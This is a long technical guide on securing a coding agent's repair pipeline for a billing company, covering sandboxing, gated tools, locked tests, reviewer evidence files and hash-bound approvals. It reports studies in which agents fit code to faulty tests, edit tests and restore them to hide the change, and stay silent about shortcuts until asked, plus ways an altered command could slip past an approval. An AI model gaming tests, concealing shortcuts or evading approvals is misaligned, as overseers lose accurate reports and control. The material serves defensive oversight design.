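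Even a tool that only runs the tests lets the agent run its own commands, because the tests execute code that the agent has just written. For example, the agent could add a command to the billing code that overwrites a test file when the tests run. Restrictions therefore have to apply to the running program as well as to the agent's list of tools. The company can run the tests in a container (an isolated environment) that has no credentials, cannot write to the test files and can reach only the test server. A script that tries to open a live database will then fail, whichever tool started it.

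### Tools that depend on the stage

A pipeline's designer can give the agent different tools at each stage. *StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which an ordinary program, the orchestrator, starts a separate agent for each stage and gives it only that stage's instructions and tools. When the agent finishes, a validator examines the files it produced, without relying on its account of them. If something is missing, the orchestrator reruns the stage with the same tools and a list of the missing items. If the stage still fails after a fixed number of retries, the whole run stops. The orchestrator also keeps the official record of completed stages, which the agent cannot edit.

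The retry therefore gives the agent new information without expanding what it can do, as the rule for correction requires. Huang and colleagues insist that the underlying software, not the prompt, must withhold the tools.

They also argue that compliance with such gates does not depend on the length of the prompt. If a run has m gates and each fails with probability δ, the chance that all of them work is

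(1 − δ)ᵐ

If ten gates each fail 1% of the time, all ten work correctly only about 90% of the time. To find gates that never reject anything, the system deliberately damages sample files and tests whether the gates report an error.

The evidence for StateGate comes from one security audit. StateGate was the only one of four set-ups to find the hidden vulnerability. Another set-up with gates converted 25,232 files into readable code but analysed only 19 of them. The experiment compares complete systems, so it cannot show how much the tool lists contributed.

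Access to a tool can also depend on conditions the run must meet. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns the policies of simulated customer services into maps of required steps. A second language model, the verifier, must confirm the preceding steps before the agent gets a tool that changes data. The verifier accepts a fact only if a tool result supports it, and it looks for consent in the customer's own messages.

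With GPT 5.4 in both roles, the average share of tasks the agent solved in all four runs rose from 42% to 62%. Most of the gain came from telephone support, where the order of steps matters most and the share rose from 19% to 61%. A system that checked only the final change to the data reached 20% there. By the time an agent requests the change, it may already have skipped a step, which the check cannot restore.

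The gate that Kang and colleagues tested removes only the first unauthorised change after each customer message. It explains which step is missing but lets further changes through until the next message, so an agent that ignores the explanation and repeats the call will succeed. This would be a serious flaw in a correction loop, where repeated calls after a rejection are normal.

In the billing pipeline, the agent should have access to the tool that alters the invoice table only when a copy of the old amounts exists, the held-out check has passed and the engineer has approved the command. Repeated requests from the agent should not override these conditions.

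### Code fitted to the tests

Even when the tests are locked and the credentials are out of reach, the agent can write code that recognises a test case. Researchers study this with impossible tasks, in which the tests contradict the written description, so any solution that passes must be incorrect.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) introduced the method of changing the expected result of one test, or adding a test that contradicts another, and instructing agents to follow the task description if it conflicts with the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks that involved repairs to large software projects and had one altered test result. Some models mostly edited the tests. Others also wrote code for the test's exact input, made a function return different results on successive calls, or redefined "equal" to make every comparison succeed.

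Hiding the tests reduced false passes to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and worked especially well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests. However, agents could still write code fitted to the tests. This supports having the billing company combine read-only ordinary tests with the held-out check.

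When agents could resubmit after a failure, their average success rate on solvable tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but their rate of false passes on contradictory tasks also rose, from 33% to 38%. Giving agents a way to stop and flag the task for a person cut the rate of false passes from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. This option had much less effect on Opus 4.1, so a company should test whether its own model uses it.

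All of these models are now old. In *Truthgate*, a single-author preprint from November 2026, Ghosh repeats the test with three newer Anthropic models. Each task was small, requiring one Python function, and an agent could submit up to three times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). All of these passes were on tasks with one altered result, and came from code fitted to the faulty test. No model passed a task whose tests contradicted each other.

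Nine more false passes occurred in runs where the instructions announced a review, bringing the total to 55. In 16 of the 55, the agent wrote the special case into its first version of the code, before it had run any test. It saw the faulty result in the test file and wrote code to match. Locking the tests would not have prevented these passes, because the agent did not need to edit the tests, nor would a retry limit, because no test had failed first. The number of consecutive failed test runs also distinguished false passes from other runs no better than chance. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that false passes are a risk even when no check has failed.

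In three Sonnet runs, the agent changed the faulty test so that it always passed, ran the tests and then restored the original, so only the log of tool calls showed the edit. Comparing the test files before and after a run would miss this, but making them read-only prevents it.

### What a sentence in the instructions can do

Ghosh also tested whether one added sentence could reduce Sonnet's false passes on the same 60 impossible tasks.

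| Sentence added to the instructions | False passes |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work and the test results | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 |

Sonnet solved 28 or 29 of 30 solvable tasks with each sentence, compared with 29 without one, which rules out a large loss of useful work but not a small one. The sentence about recording again reduced false passes in a second experiment, from 24 to 6. In a third group of runs, the agent also had a tool that the instructions falsely described as unrecorded. The agent produced four false passes, none with that tool. The sentence that mentions no observer worked best, so fear of detection may not explain the effect.

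Suppose 2% of the billing company's 240 repairs a month run into a faulty test. At Sonnet's rate without an added sentence, the agent would fit its code to the faulty test about twice a month. At Sonnet's rate with the most effective sentence, this would happen about once a year.

That estimate may be too optimistic for larger programs. Zhong and colleagues also found that strict instructions could cut GPT-5's false passes from over 85% to 1% on small tasks, but on repairs to large projects, stricter instructions cut them only from 66% to 54%. Adding the sentence is easy, but the company should keep every lock it would need without the sentence.

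### Asking the agent what it did

After each of the 55 false passes, Ghosh had the same model write a final report to the user covering what it had changed, why, and anything else the user should know. All 55 reports disclosed the special case. Before being asked for a report, Sonnet and Opus disclosed none of their 52 false passes and mostly wrote no text, while Haiku disclosed two of its three.

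In the billing pipeline, then, a passing test should trigger one more question to the agent, and the answer should go to whoever reviews the repair. The request asked for anything the user should know, which invited disclosure, and a model under pressure to look successful might answer differently. If the agent reports a special case, that is a good reason to stop the run, but not reporting one is weak evidence that the code is sound.

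### A reviewer that may only read

A language model can also look for fitted code directly. Ghosh gave a second copy of Sonnet the full record of each run, and it identified all 55 false passes. It also flagged 5 of 202 correct passes (about 2.5%), though those runs did contain oddities, such as code written to fit an error in a supposedly sound test. Fixed rules, which checked for signs such as test values copied into the solution, caught only 27 of the 55 false passes and missed special cases that contained no such value.

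The special cases were obvious, and the reviewer was from the same model family as the agents. The reviewer did equally well when it read only the agents' final reports, which disclosed everything, so the experiment is a weak test of whether it can find what an agent leaves out.

Such a reviewer doesn't need to be able to change anything. If it could edit the billing code, nobody would have reviewed its changes, and it might remove the obstacle in the same way as the first agent. A good starting point is auto mode's list of tools that cannot alter anything, which includes reading files, searching text and navigating code. Running tests doesn't belong on that list because tests execute code. The reviewer can instead read the results that the pipeline recorded, or work in a disposable copy of the environment. In experiments by Li and colleagues on when to help an agent, a critic checked the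 run in a copy of the environment restored to the step under review.

A reviewer that reads the project's files may also find instructions an attacker planted there. If the reviewer can only accept or reject, the worst result is a wrong verdict, which the held-out check may still correct.

### What a held-out check catches

In Ghosh's experiments, the held-out check consisted of the original, correct tests. The software ran them on a copy of the agent's work after the agent's environment had shut down. The tests exposed every false pass because they included the same input as the faulty test, with the right answer.

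A company's held-out check may not have that advantage. Suppose an ordinary test wrongly requires a charge of 50 dollars for customer 23, who owes 45 under the terms, and the agent adds a line that charges that customer 50. The rest of its code is correct. If none of the 200 invoices in the held-out check covers a case like customer 23's, they will all come out right and the check will miss the added line.

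The check works much better when the ordinary tests are correct but the agent has not found a general fix. For example, code that returns the expected totals for forty known customers but double-bills everyone else will fail on almost any new invoice for another customer. The held-out set should therefore include new cases of every kind the ordinary tests cover, plus some of the existing test cases with amounts that an accountant has verified separately.

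### When the test is wrong

A reasonable objection to locking tests is that tests are sometimes wrong, and agents often have good reason to edit them. The Qwen Team found tests that checked something unrelated to the task and tests that required a spelling mistake in the output. In Ghosh's study, one of the supposedly solvable tasks had a test that contradicted the task's description. An agent that isn't allowed to edit such a test has to give up or write bad code to pass it.

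Letting the agent correct the test, however, makes it the judge of its own work. The agent may be right that the test is faulty, but it could also change a sound test that it has misunderstood. The check passes in both cases, so a pass doesn't show whether the original test was faulty.

A better answer is to give the agent a tool for reporting a faulty test. The agent names the test, the test's expected result, the result the agent believes is correct, and the passage in the fault report or the company's terms that supports it. Using the tool stops the run and opens a decision point, where an engineer either corrects the test or sends the work back with an explanation. The agent gets no write access to the test, even if the agent is right, and the attempt does not count against the retry limit.

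Clear instructions help agents use such an option. In a small pilot, Ghosh gave Qwen3.5-4B, a much weaker model, toy repair tasks with contradictory tests. When Ghosh did not forbid editing tests, the agent changed the contradictory test in 9 of 12 runs and disclosed this each time. When Ghosh forbade it and asked the agent to say so if the tests could not all pass, the agent reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without that request, it declared 4 of 12 tasks done, though it disclosed the problem.

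The reporting tool would be clumsy for deliberate changes. If the company starts giving credit by the day instead of by the month, dozens of expected totals in the tests have to change. The plan can list those tests for the engineer's approval, and a separate stage can update them while the billing code is read-only. The next stage then edits the code while the tests are read-only, so no stage can change both the code and the tests used to judge it.

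Agents may also report a sound test as faulty, either by mistake or because a report ends a difficult task. The engineer should therefore compare the test with the company's terms before reading the agent's argument. If 5% of the 12 daily fault reports lead the agent to report a test, the engineer sees about three such cases a week. The company should record what share of them are right. A low share means the agent is using the tool to avoid hard repairs, and a high share means the tests need work.

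### Permissions for the billing agent

The table covers code editing and testing in steps 3 and 4. The tool access listed in the correction column is never broader than that in the column before it.

| Resource | First attempt | During correction | If the agent needs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing code | Write to its own copy | Write only to files named in the plan or the failure message | The pipeline adds other billing files; an engineer decides about shared ones |
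| Existing tests | Read | Read | It reports a faulty check, and an engineer decides |
| New tests | Add | Add | An engineer decides whether they join the permanent tests |
| Held-out check | No access | No access | None; a failure goes to an engineer |
| Checker settings | Read | Read | An engineer changes them outside the run |
| Dependencies | Install versions listed in the manifest | The same | An engineer approves a change to the manifest |
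| Shell and interpreters | Only inside the container, with the classifier on | The same | An engineer runs the command |
| Credentials | None | None | It reports the login error |
| Network | The test server only | The same | An engineer supplies the file or data |
| Database | Made-up customers only | The same | The live table opens at step 6, for an approved command |
| Permission rules and logs | No access | No access | A person changes the rules between runs |

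## What to show the person who decides

The billing agent can't access the live invoice table until an engineer approves its command, and she has about five minutes to decide. The company's cost estimates assumed that she would catch 60% of faulty commands. Whether she can do that depends largely on what she sees in the evidence file.

### Why active reviewers still miss faults

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each built six small Python features with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code was wrong but passed the automatic checks. Participants had been told that these checks covered only basic functions. They repaired 28 of 71 such faults (39%). When they missed one, they still rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

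Few of them had simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than the required check, but often what they did could not have exposed the fault. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges and ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

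Participants produced a result that exposed the fault in 35 cases and recognised the fault in 30, so in about half of all cases they never saw such a result. An evidence file can supply one, as long as it includes something that would look different if the work were wrong.

### The contents of the file

| Item | What it contains | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | One question, and the name of the person responsible for the result | The pipeline |
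| Action | The exact command and the system it will run on | The pipeline |
| Effect | How many records change, examples before and after, and how long the company can undo the change | The pipeline, from a trial run on a copy |
| Checks | Each result, and what the check tested | The pipeline |
| Failed attempts | Each rejected version, the reason, and what changed next | The pipeline |
| Gaps | What no check covered, and what the agent assumed or could not find | The pipeline and the agent |
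| Choices | What happens after each possible answer | The pipeline |

Vendors recommend similar lists. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends showing the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the execution history. The consultancy Thoughtworks recommends showing each requirement with its test and the result, along with the risk and how to reverse the change. Neither offers measurements. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists as an open question which evidence improves the review of AI-written code.

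The case for showing before-and-after examples is fairly good. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about reviewing code. For AI-written changes, 55.2% said that reasoning through critical cases themselves was enough evidence for approval, compared with 28.5% for changes written by people. The survey measured what reviewers want, which may differ from what helps them catch faults. The pipeline should pick the examples by a fixed rule, because an agent may pick cases already shown to work.

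Failed attempts belong in the file because the latest version isn't always the best one. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined a workflow in which several copies of a model discuss an answer. In one run on 371 maths tasks, 36 answers went from right to wrong during the discussion and only 6 from wrong to right. A repair loop can lose a correct version in the same way, although these tasks were not code repairs.

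Seeing a failure may also make a reviewer more alert. Dissanayake's participants repaired 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

### Records, claims and second opinions

The file mixes three kinds of content that deserve different amounts of trust. A *record* is something the pipeline's software measured or stored, such as the command's text or the number of rows it changed. A *claim* is a statement by the agent, such as its account of what caused the fault. An *assessment* is another model's evaluation of the work.

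Without labels, the person deciding can easily mistake a claim for a record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who asked a web agent to order food. The agent's log said it had added three items to the cart, and the person believed it, but the cart held only two. "Tests pass" is likewise a claim until the file contains the result of the test run.

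Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, checked what Claude models told the user while building a 21,000-line program. Their statements were accurate 94.3% of the time when the models reported or verified a fact, 89.3% when they diagnosed a cause, and 79.4% when they proposed a design fix. These figures come from a single project, but they suggest that a reviewer should be most careful with claims that a proposed change will solve the problem. Most approval requests contain such a claim.

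A second model's assessment should come with a note of what the model read and what it was asked. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that over 95% of AI reviewers' comments concerned code defects or improvements, while people also commented on testing and on whether they understood the change. An assessment of "no problems found" may therefore not cover whether the company wants the change at all.

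Labels probably do little by themselves. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues (2026), in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the code as human or AI work had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. The labels showed who wrote the code, not how reliable a statement was. Still, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an origin label doesn't verify anything. Putting each claim beside a record that could contradict it is more useful.

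Since the agents in Ghosh's experiments rarely disclosed a special case until asked for a report, the pipeline should ask directly about shortcuts and doubts. Four questions cover most of what a reviewer needs:

- Did you work around any check, error or instruction?
- What did you assume that nobody told you?
- What did you look for and not find?
- Which part are you least sure of?

The answers go into the file labelled as claims.

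### Whether explanations help

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance on AI advice into two groups. One gets people to weigh the evidence themselves, and the other helps them judge the AI system through explanations or statements of its certainty.

The second approach had a mixed record before agents became common. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites Bansal and colleagues (2021), among others, as finding that confidence scores and explanations don't reliably help people tell good advice from bad, and can make them accept more bad advice. Explanations that argue for both answers reduced over-reliance, but people then rejected more good advice.

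Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI fact-checking assistant's output help people judge whether AI-written sentences are accurate. Participants were split into ten groups of about 72 people, and all but one group saw some part of the assistant's work. The main analysis covered 280 sentences for which the assistant's confidence in its verdict was low, and about 60% of those verdicts were correct.

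Search results and quotations from sources helped participants most. They raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the assistant's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the verdict was right, but made it significantly lower than with no help where the verdict was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In a later round, when participants were more practised, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate.

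Checking a sentence is simpler than judging an agent's actions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came closer to the engineer's task by asking 12 employees of a technology firm to judge a web agent's answers from a record of its steps. Half of the answers were wrong. Each participant used an ordinary log for some answers and, for others, a display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked to the steps.

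| | Ordinary log | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The standardised effects were 0.18 for accuracy, −0.65 for time and 0.85 for confidence, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. With 12 people, the first two could be due to chance. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms.

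The added confidence may have come from the green ticks beside completed requirements. The researchers wrote the list from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick whenever the agent claimed to have met it. This is a strong reason for the billing company to let only recorded results produce a tick.

### Length and order

A full log contains the fault, but the reader can still miss it. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent compared the cost of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets. In six runs it couldn't find a child's price and guessed one, and only three of the participants noticed. A summary that gave just the final saving would have left out the guess.

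Summaries of the agent's process seem especially risky. In a second study, 12 participants identified 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. The study tested the two formats on different tasks, which may account for some of the gap, and the list took longer to review.

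A sensible compromise is one page of results, with each item linked to the part of the log behind it. Better navigation saves time. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports that eight people answered questions about an agent's run in 90 seconds each with a purpose-built display, instead of 145. But they had been told what information to find, whereas a reviewer doesn't know where the fault is.

The page should still leave her time to think. Dissanayake's participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time went into the repair itself, but the figures suggest that five minutes may be too short for an unfamiliar command.

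Order matters because a reviewer who sees the agent's recommendation first may decide before examining the case. Jain and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021) for the finding that people rely less on wrong advice if they must make a decision before seeing it. Deciding first takes more effort, and the finding comes from decision aids, not from approvals of agents' actions. Showing the recommendation first is faster and helps when the agent is right, so it suits low-stakes decisions like the plan reviews. For the database change, the engineer should judge first because a wrong approval would do far more harm than a wrong rejection.

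Before asking for approval, the pipeline can show the person deciding two or three invoices and ask what each customer owes, because she can answer "Would you approve this?" by reflex. It waits until she has entered the amounts to show what the command would store, followed by the agent's recommendation and the second model's assessment.

### The choices

The person who decides needs more options than "approve" and "reject". When an agent asked for approval, Grunde-McLaughlin's participants wanted to be able to propose an alternative, or to return to the step with the error, change it and continue from there. They also wanted to see how a revised plan differed from the previous one. The system for testing language models in *One-Eval* (Shen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) works in this way. The user can approve the plan, edit it or refine the original request. If the request changes, the system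 plans again until the user confirms.

If the billing engineer *approves* the command, the pipeline runs it exactly as it appears in the file. If she *edits* it, the pipeline repeats the trial run and shows her the new results, since nobody has checked her version. If she *rejects* it, the table stays as it is and the run ends.

If she *sends it back*, she names a stage and gives a reason. A command that selects the wrong invoices goes back to the stage that wrote it. If the company should issue credits instead of altering old invoices, the work goes back to the planning stage. Without a named stage, the agent may keep revising a command based on a bad plan.

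If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, AWS advises passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. It also advises recording who decided, when and why.

### When one reviewer is not enough

Several independent judgements are more accurate than one. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, individuals who saw the search results and quotations judged 75.1% of the hardest sentences correctly, while majority votes were correct on 84.5%. But each sentence had several votes, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of adding just one colleague.

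If either of two people can stop a command and each catches 60% of faults independently, together they catch

1 − 0.4² = 84%

Two reviewers are unlikely to miss faults independently of each other, because some faults are hard for everybody. Dissanayake's participants repaired 75% of the faults in the billing task but only 8% in another task. At those rates, two reviewers would catch 94% of the first kind and 15% of the second.

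A second review of every database command would save only slightly more than it costs. In the company's illustrative figures, 1% of commands are wrong and the first engineer misses 40% of those. A second engineer who catches 60% of the missed errors prevents an average loss of $48 per command, and the review costs $40. The gain disappears if the missed errors are harder to see. The company should therefore reserve a second engineer for unusually large changes and hide the first engineer's verdict until the second has decided.

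A specialist is the better choice when the reviewer can't say what the right result would be. An engineer who doesn't know how a refund affects sales tax needs an accountant, since a second engineer probably wouldn't know either. In Dissanayake's study, beginners in Python repaired 17% of hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The company should choose reviewers for their knowledge of billing.

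### Two files for the same command

Suppose the repaired billing program works and the agent proposes to correct 3,000 March invoices. Customers who changed plans paid for both, but under the company's terms they owe only the price of the new plan. The agent's command subtracts the old plan's price from each stored amount.

To test the review, the company plants a fault. Support staff have already corrected 140 of these invoices by hand, and the command doesn't exclude them, so it would subtract the old price a second time. All details in both files are illustrative. This file invites a reflex approval:

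> **Approve the database update for the double-billing fix?**
>
> The fault is fixed. All tests pass, including the held-out check. This update corrects the 3,000 affected invoices. A backup exists. A second model reviewed the command and found no problems. Recommendation: approve.
>
> Approve / Reject

The other file opens with the question "May the pipeline change the stored amounts of 3,000 March invoices?" and examples from a trial run on a copy of the table. The pipeline groups the invoices by who last changed them and takes one example from each group. The last column stays hidden until the engineer enters what each customer owes.

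| Last changed by | Invoices | Example | Stored now | After the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing program | 2,860 | Moved from a $20 plan to a $50 plan | $70 | $50 |
| Support staff | 140 | Moved from a $20 plan to a $50 plan | $50 | $30 |

The rest of the page follows.

| Item | Content | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible person | The lead billing engineer | Record |
| Action | On the live invoice table: subtract the old plan's price from the amount of every March invoice whose customer changed plans (link to the exact command) | Record |
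| Terms | In the month of a change, the customer pays only for the new plan | Record |
| Undo | The pipeline saved a copy at 14:05. Restoring it works until 18:00, when the accounting software reads the new amounts | Record |
| Checks | Ordinary tests 40 of 40, held-out check 200 of 200. Both tested the new billing program, and neither ran this command | Record |
| Failed attempts | Version 1 selected 3,412 invoices, some from customers who never changed plans. Version 2 selects only customers who did | Record |
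| Not tested | The command's effect on invoices that someone has edited by hand | Record |
| Shortcuts and doubts | "I assumed that each stored amount is what the billing program first charged." | Agent's claim |
| Recommendation | Approve | Agent's claim |
| Second model | "The command matches the plan." It read both, but not the table | Assessment |
| Choices | Approve: the command runs once. Edit: the trial run repeats. Reject: the table stays as it is. Send back: to the plan or to the writing of the command, with a reason | Record |

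An engineer who enters $50 for both customers sees that the command would store $30 for one of them. She sends the work back to the stage that wrote the command and explains that the command must skip invoices already corrected.

The only false statement in the short file is that the update corrects the invoices, and nothing else in the file could show the engineer that it is false. The tests did pass, but they tested a different program. The engineer would have read the same words if the command had been sound.

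The extra length matters much less than the $30. Without the row for support staff, the longer file would take more time to read and would hardly be more likely to expose the fault. The company must therefore set the rule for choosing examples before anyone plants a fault. Otherwise, the test would show only that reviewers can find what someone has put in front of them. Some engineers will overlook the row even when it is there, as Dissanayake's participants overlooked a revealing result in 5 of the 35 cases where they had one.

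Once an engineer has found this fault, the company should add a check for it to the pipeline. The check can compare each of the 3,000 new amounts with what the repaired billing program would charge, and reject the command if any differ. The engineer can then spend her five minutes looking for faults that no check covers yet.

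## Making an approval apply to one exact action

The engineer can protect the invoice table by reading the command carefully only if the command she read is the one that runs. Suppose the agent has rewritten its command to skip the 140 invoices that support staff corrected by hand. The new check passes, and she approves a change to the other 2,860 March invoices. These and the company's other figures below are illustrative.

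Before the command runs, the agent notices that its date range ends as 31 March begins, so it misses 35 customers who changed plans that day. The agent extends the range to midnight at the end of the month. But 410 customers had scheduled a plan change for exactly midnight, and the new range includes them too. They owe the full price of their old plan for March, and the altered command would cut their invoices from 20 dollars to nothing. If the pipeline has stored only "database change approved", the altered command runs under the old approval, even though the engineer hasn't reviewed it and the check hasn't run on it.

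Released products have had faults of this kind. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 faults that the makers of three agent products had disclosed and fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after a change to something it depended on, such as the contents of an approved script. These cases do not show how common such faults are.

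### How a run pauses and resumes

A pipeline that waits for a person goes through six steps:

1. It saves the run's state, including the conversation, the finished steps and the proposed command.
2. It sends the request, with an identifier and the evidence file.
3. It ends the running process and releases any database locks, so that a reviewer's lunch break doesn't hold up other work.
4. It records the decision, who made it, when, and exactly what it covers.
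5. It checks that nothing relevant has changed during the wait.
6. It loads the saved state and carries out the action.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes most of these steps for the company's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. When a tool call needs approval, the toolkit records an interruption instead of running the tool. It returns the pending requests and a state that the developer can store. The developer's application approves or rejects each request and continues the same run from that state. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, no server has to keep running while the requests are pending.

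Saved state includes whatever data the developer attached to the run, so a password in that data ends up in storage. The agent's code may change during a long wait, so OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the state and resuming with the matching version of the code.

LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, also saves the state and by default waits indefinitely for an answer. It then restarts the interrupted step from the beginning, not from the line where it paused. If the billing step notifies the accountants and then asks for approval, they get a second notice when the run resumes. LangChain therefore advises developers to put actions that affect other systems after the pause, or to make them safe to repeat.

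Checking for changes is mostly the developer's job. LangChain tells developers to reread prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's ready-made approval component matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in a list and doesn't reread the approval or any outside data. The Python version of OpenAI's toolkit ties each decision to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments. That would stop the agent's altered command but wouldn't reveal that somebody had changed the invoices.

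OpenAI's toolkit also has an "always approve" option, which approves a tool for the rest of the run and still applies after the run is saved and resumed. Choosing it for the tool that alters the invoice table would approve every later version of the command in advance.

Santos-Grueiro tested LangChain's component with five models by changing the relevant facts while an approval was pending. All 28 of the agents' writes went through. Adding a check at the moment of execution blocked all 28. In another test, the change came from within the run. Each model requested two writes to the same ticket together, and the second write ran even though the first had altered the ticket on which the second approval was based.

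Even when a check comes just before the action, the approval can lapse between the check and the write. When the approval and the ticket were in separate services, rechecking both caught only the approvals withdrawn before the check. The check and the write therefore have to be one indivisible operation.

Two other designs check an action again after a person approves it, so approval alone does not permit the action. In *Faramesh* (2026), the approval only updates the stored state, and the software then evaluates the action again. *Right to History* (2026) sends an approved action back through the full set of checks because the agent's permissions may have changed while the action waited.

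### The guarded-commit design

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) presents the most complete proposal, a design for actions that the pipeline cannot undo. The design stores each decision in a ledger that software can add to but not rewrite. A separate program, the commit adapter, carries out the action only if the ledger entry meets four conditions.

*Every path to the action contains an approval.* The plan maps the steps, including those where a person decides. Before the run, a validator confirms that no route reaches the action without the right kind of approval, which can differ between branches. For example, changing stored amounts may need an engineer's approval, while paying refunds needs an accountant's. Before acting, the adapter also compares the plan with the route the run took, which is supplied by the pipeline's software and never by the language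 model. The plan cannot contain loops, so a designer must write out each allowed retry as a separate step.

*The reviewer decided under the same policy and recorded state.* When the transaction starts, the software records the current version of the approval policy and the latest position in the ledger. The decision counts only if the reviewer made it under that version and at that position. An approval given when any engineer could decide therefore doesn't count for a transaction whose policy requires the lead engineer.

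*The artifact is the same.* The artifact is the exact thing the person approved, such as the text of a command. The software computes its *hash*, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the content does, and the adapter computes the hash again before acting. If the agent has changed even one date, the hashes differ and the adapter refuses to act.

The software may apply an earlier decision to a new case only if the policy version is unchanged, the relevant evidence matches exactly once minor formatting differences are removed, and the original reviewer's authority is still valid. It must record each reuse in a new ledger entry that points to the original decision, and it may not base one reuse on another. A fixed rule may also replace the reviewer if the policy defines the rule's scope and the checks the rule depends on have passed.

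Two gaps matter for the billing company. The adapter compares the decision with the policy in force when the transaction started, so tightening a rule during the wait doesn't by itself stop the action. The company should add a comparison with the current policy. The second gap is that "recorded state" means the ledger, not the invoice table. If support staff correct another invoice during the wait, the approved command still has the right hash, but it changes that invoice again.

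The approval can cover the command's effect as well as its text. The pipeline stores one hash of the command and another of the trial run's list of invoices with their old and new amounts. It then runs the command inside a database transaction, compares the actual changes with that list, and rolls back the transaction if they differ.

The comparison should cover only facts that matter to the decision. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, services that cancelled an approval after any change refused nine harmless actions, which narrower conditions allowed. For the billing company, a new telephone number in a customer's record should not cancel an approval about amounts.

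### Why the agent must not hold the password

None of these conditions matters if the agent can log in to the live database directly, because it can then bypass the adapter and run the altered command. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the person who approved a change to shared code used to be the one who could carry it out. With agents, a program may hold the login while a person reviews the work elsewhere, so the action no longer depends on the approval.

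As during self-correction, the component that executes the action should therefore hold the credential. Here, that component is the adapter. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe three ways to arrange this, and a company can combine them. The pipeline can create a short-lived credential for one transaction and one artifact and give it only to the adapter. The network can block every route to the database except through the adapter. Or the operating system can confine the agent so that it can request the action but cannot read the credential.

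The design assumes this separation but doesn't provide it, and many coding agents run commands with access to the user's own logins. The guarantee also fails if an attacker controls the adapter, the ledger or the validator. An attacker who controls only the agent can prevent an approved action but can't forge an approval.

### What the evaluation measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the validator on 999 synthetic plans. Some were sound, and in others the researchers had removed an approval, replaced it with the wrong kind, or left some paths uncovered. The validator made no mistakes. This confirms that it detects the faults its designers planted, but it doesn't show that a real agent couldn't get around it.

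They also reconstructed approval records from 271,035 recorded human decisions. The hashes matched in all 252,386 cases where the data included the artifact. They then calculated how many reviews the design could have avoided by reusing decisions and applying fixed rules, and how often the result would have differed from the person's decision.

| Recorded work | Cases | Reviews avoided by reuse | Disagreement | Avoided by reuse and rules | Disagreement |
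|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes by agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Machine translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

The disagreement rates look small because they are shares of all cases. With reuse and rules, the outcome differed in about 1% of the avoided reviews for code, 42% for translations and 38% for writing suggestions. Some of the disagreement may be a matter of taste, but the high rates suggest that the matching left out something people considered. It compared the source text and languages for translations, and the preceding text and prompt template for writing suggestions, but neither list includes the draft the person was judging.

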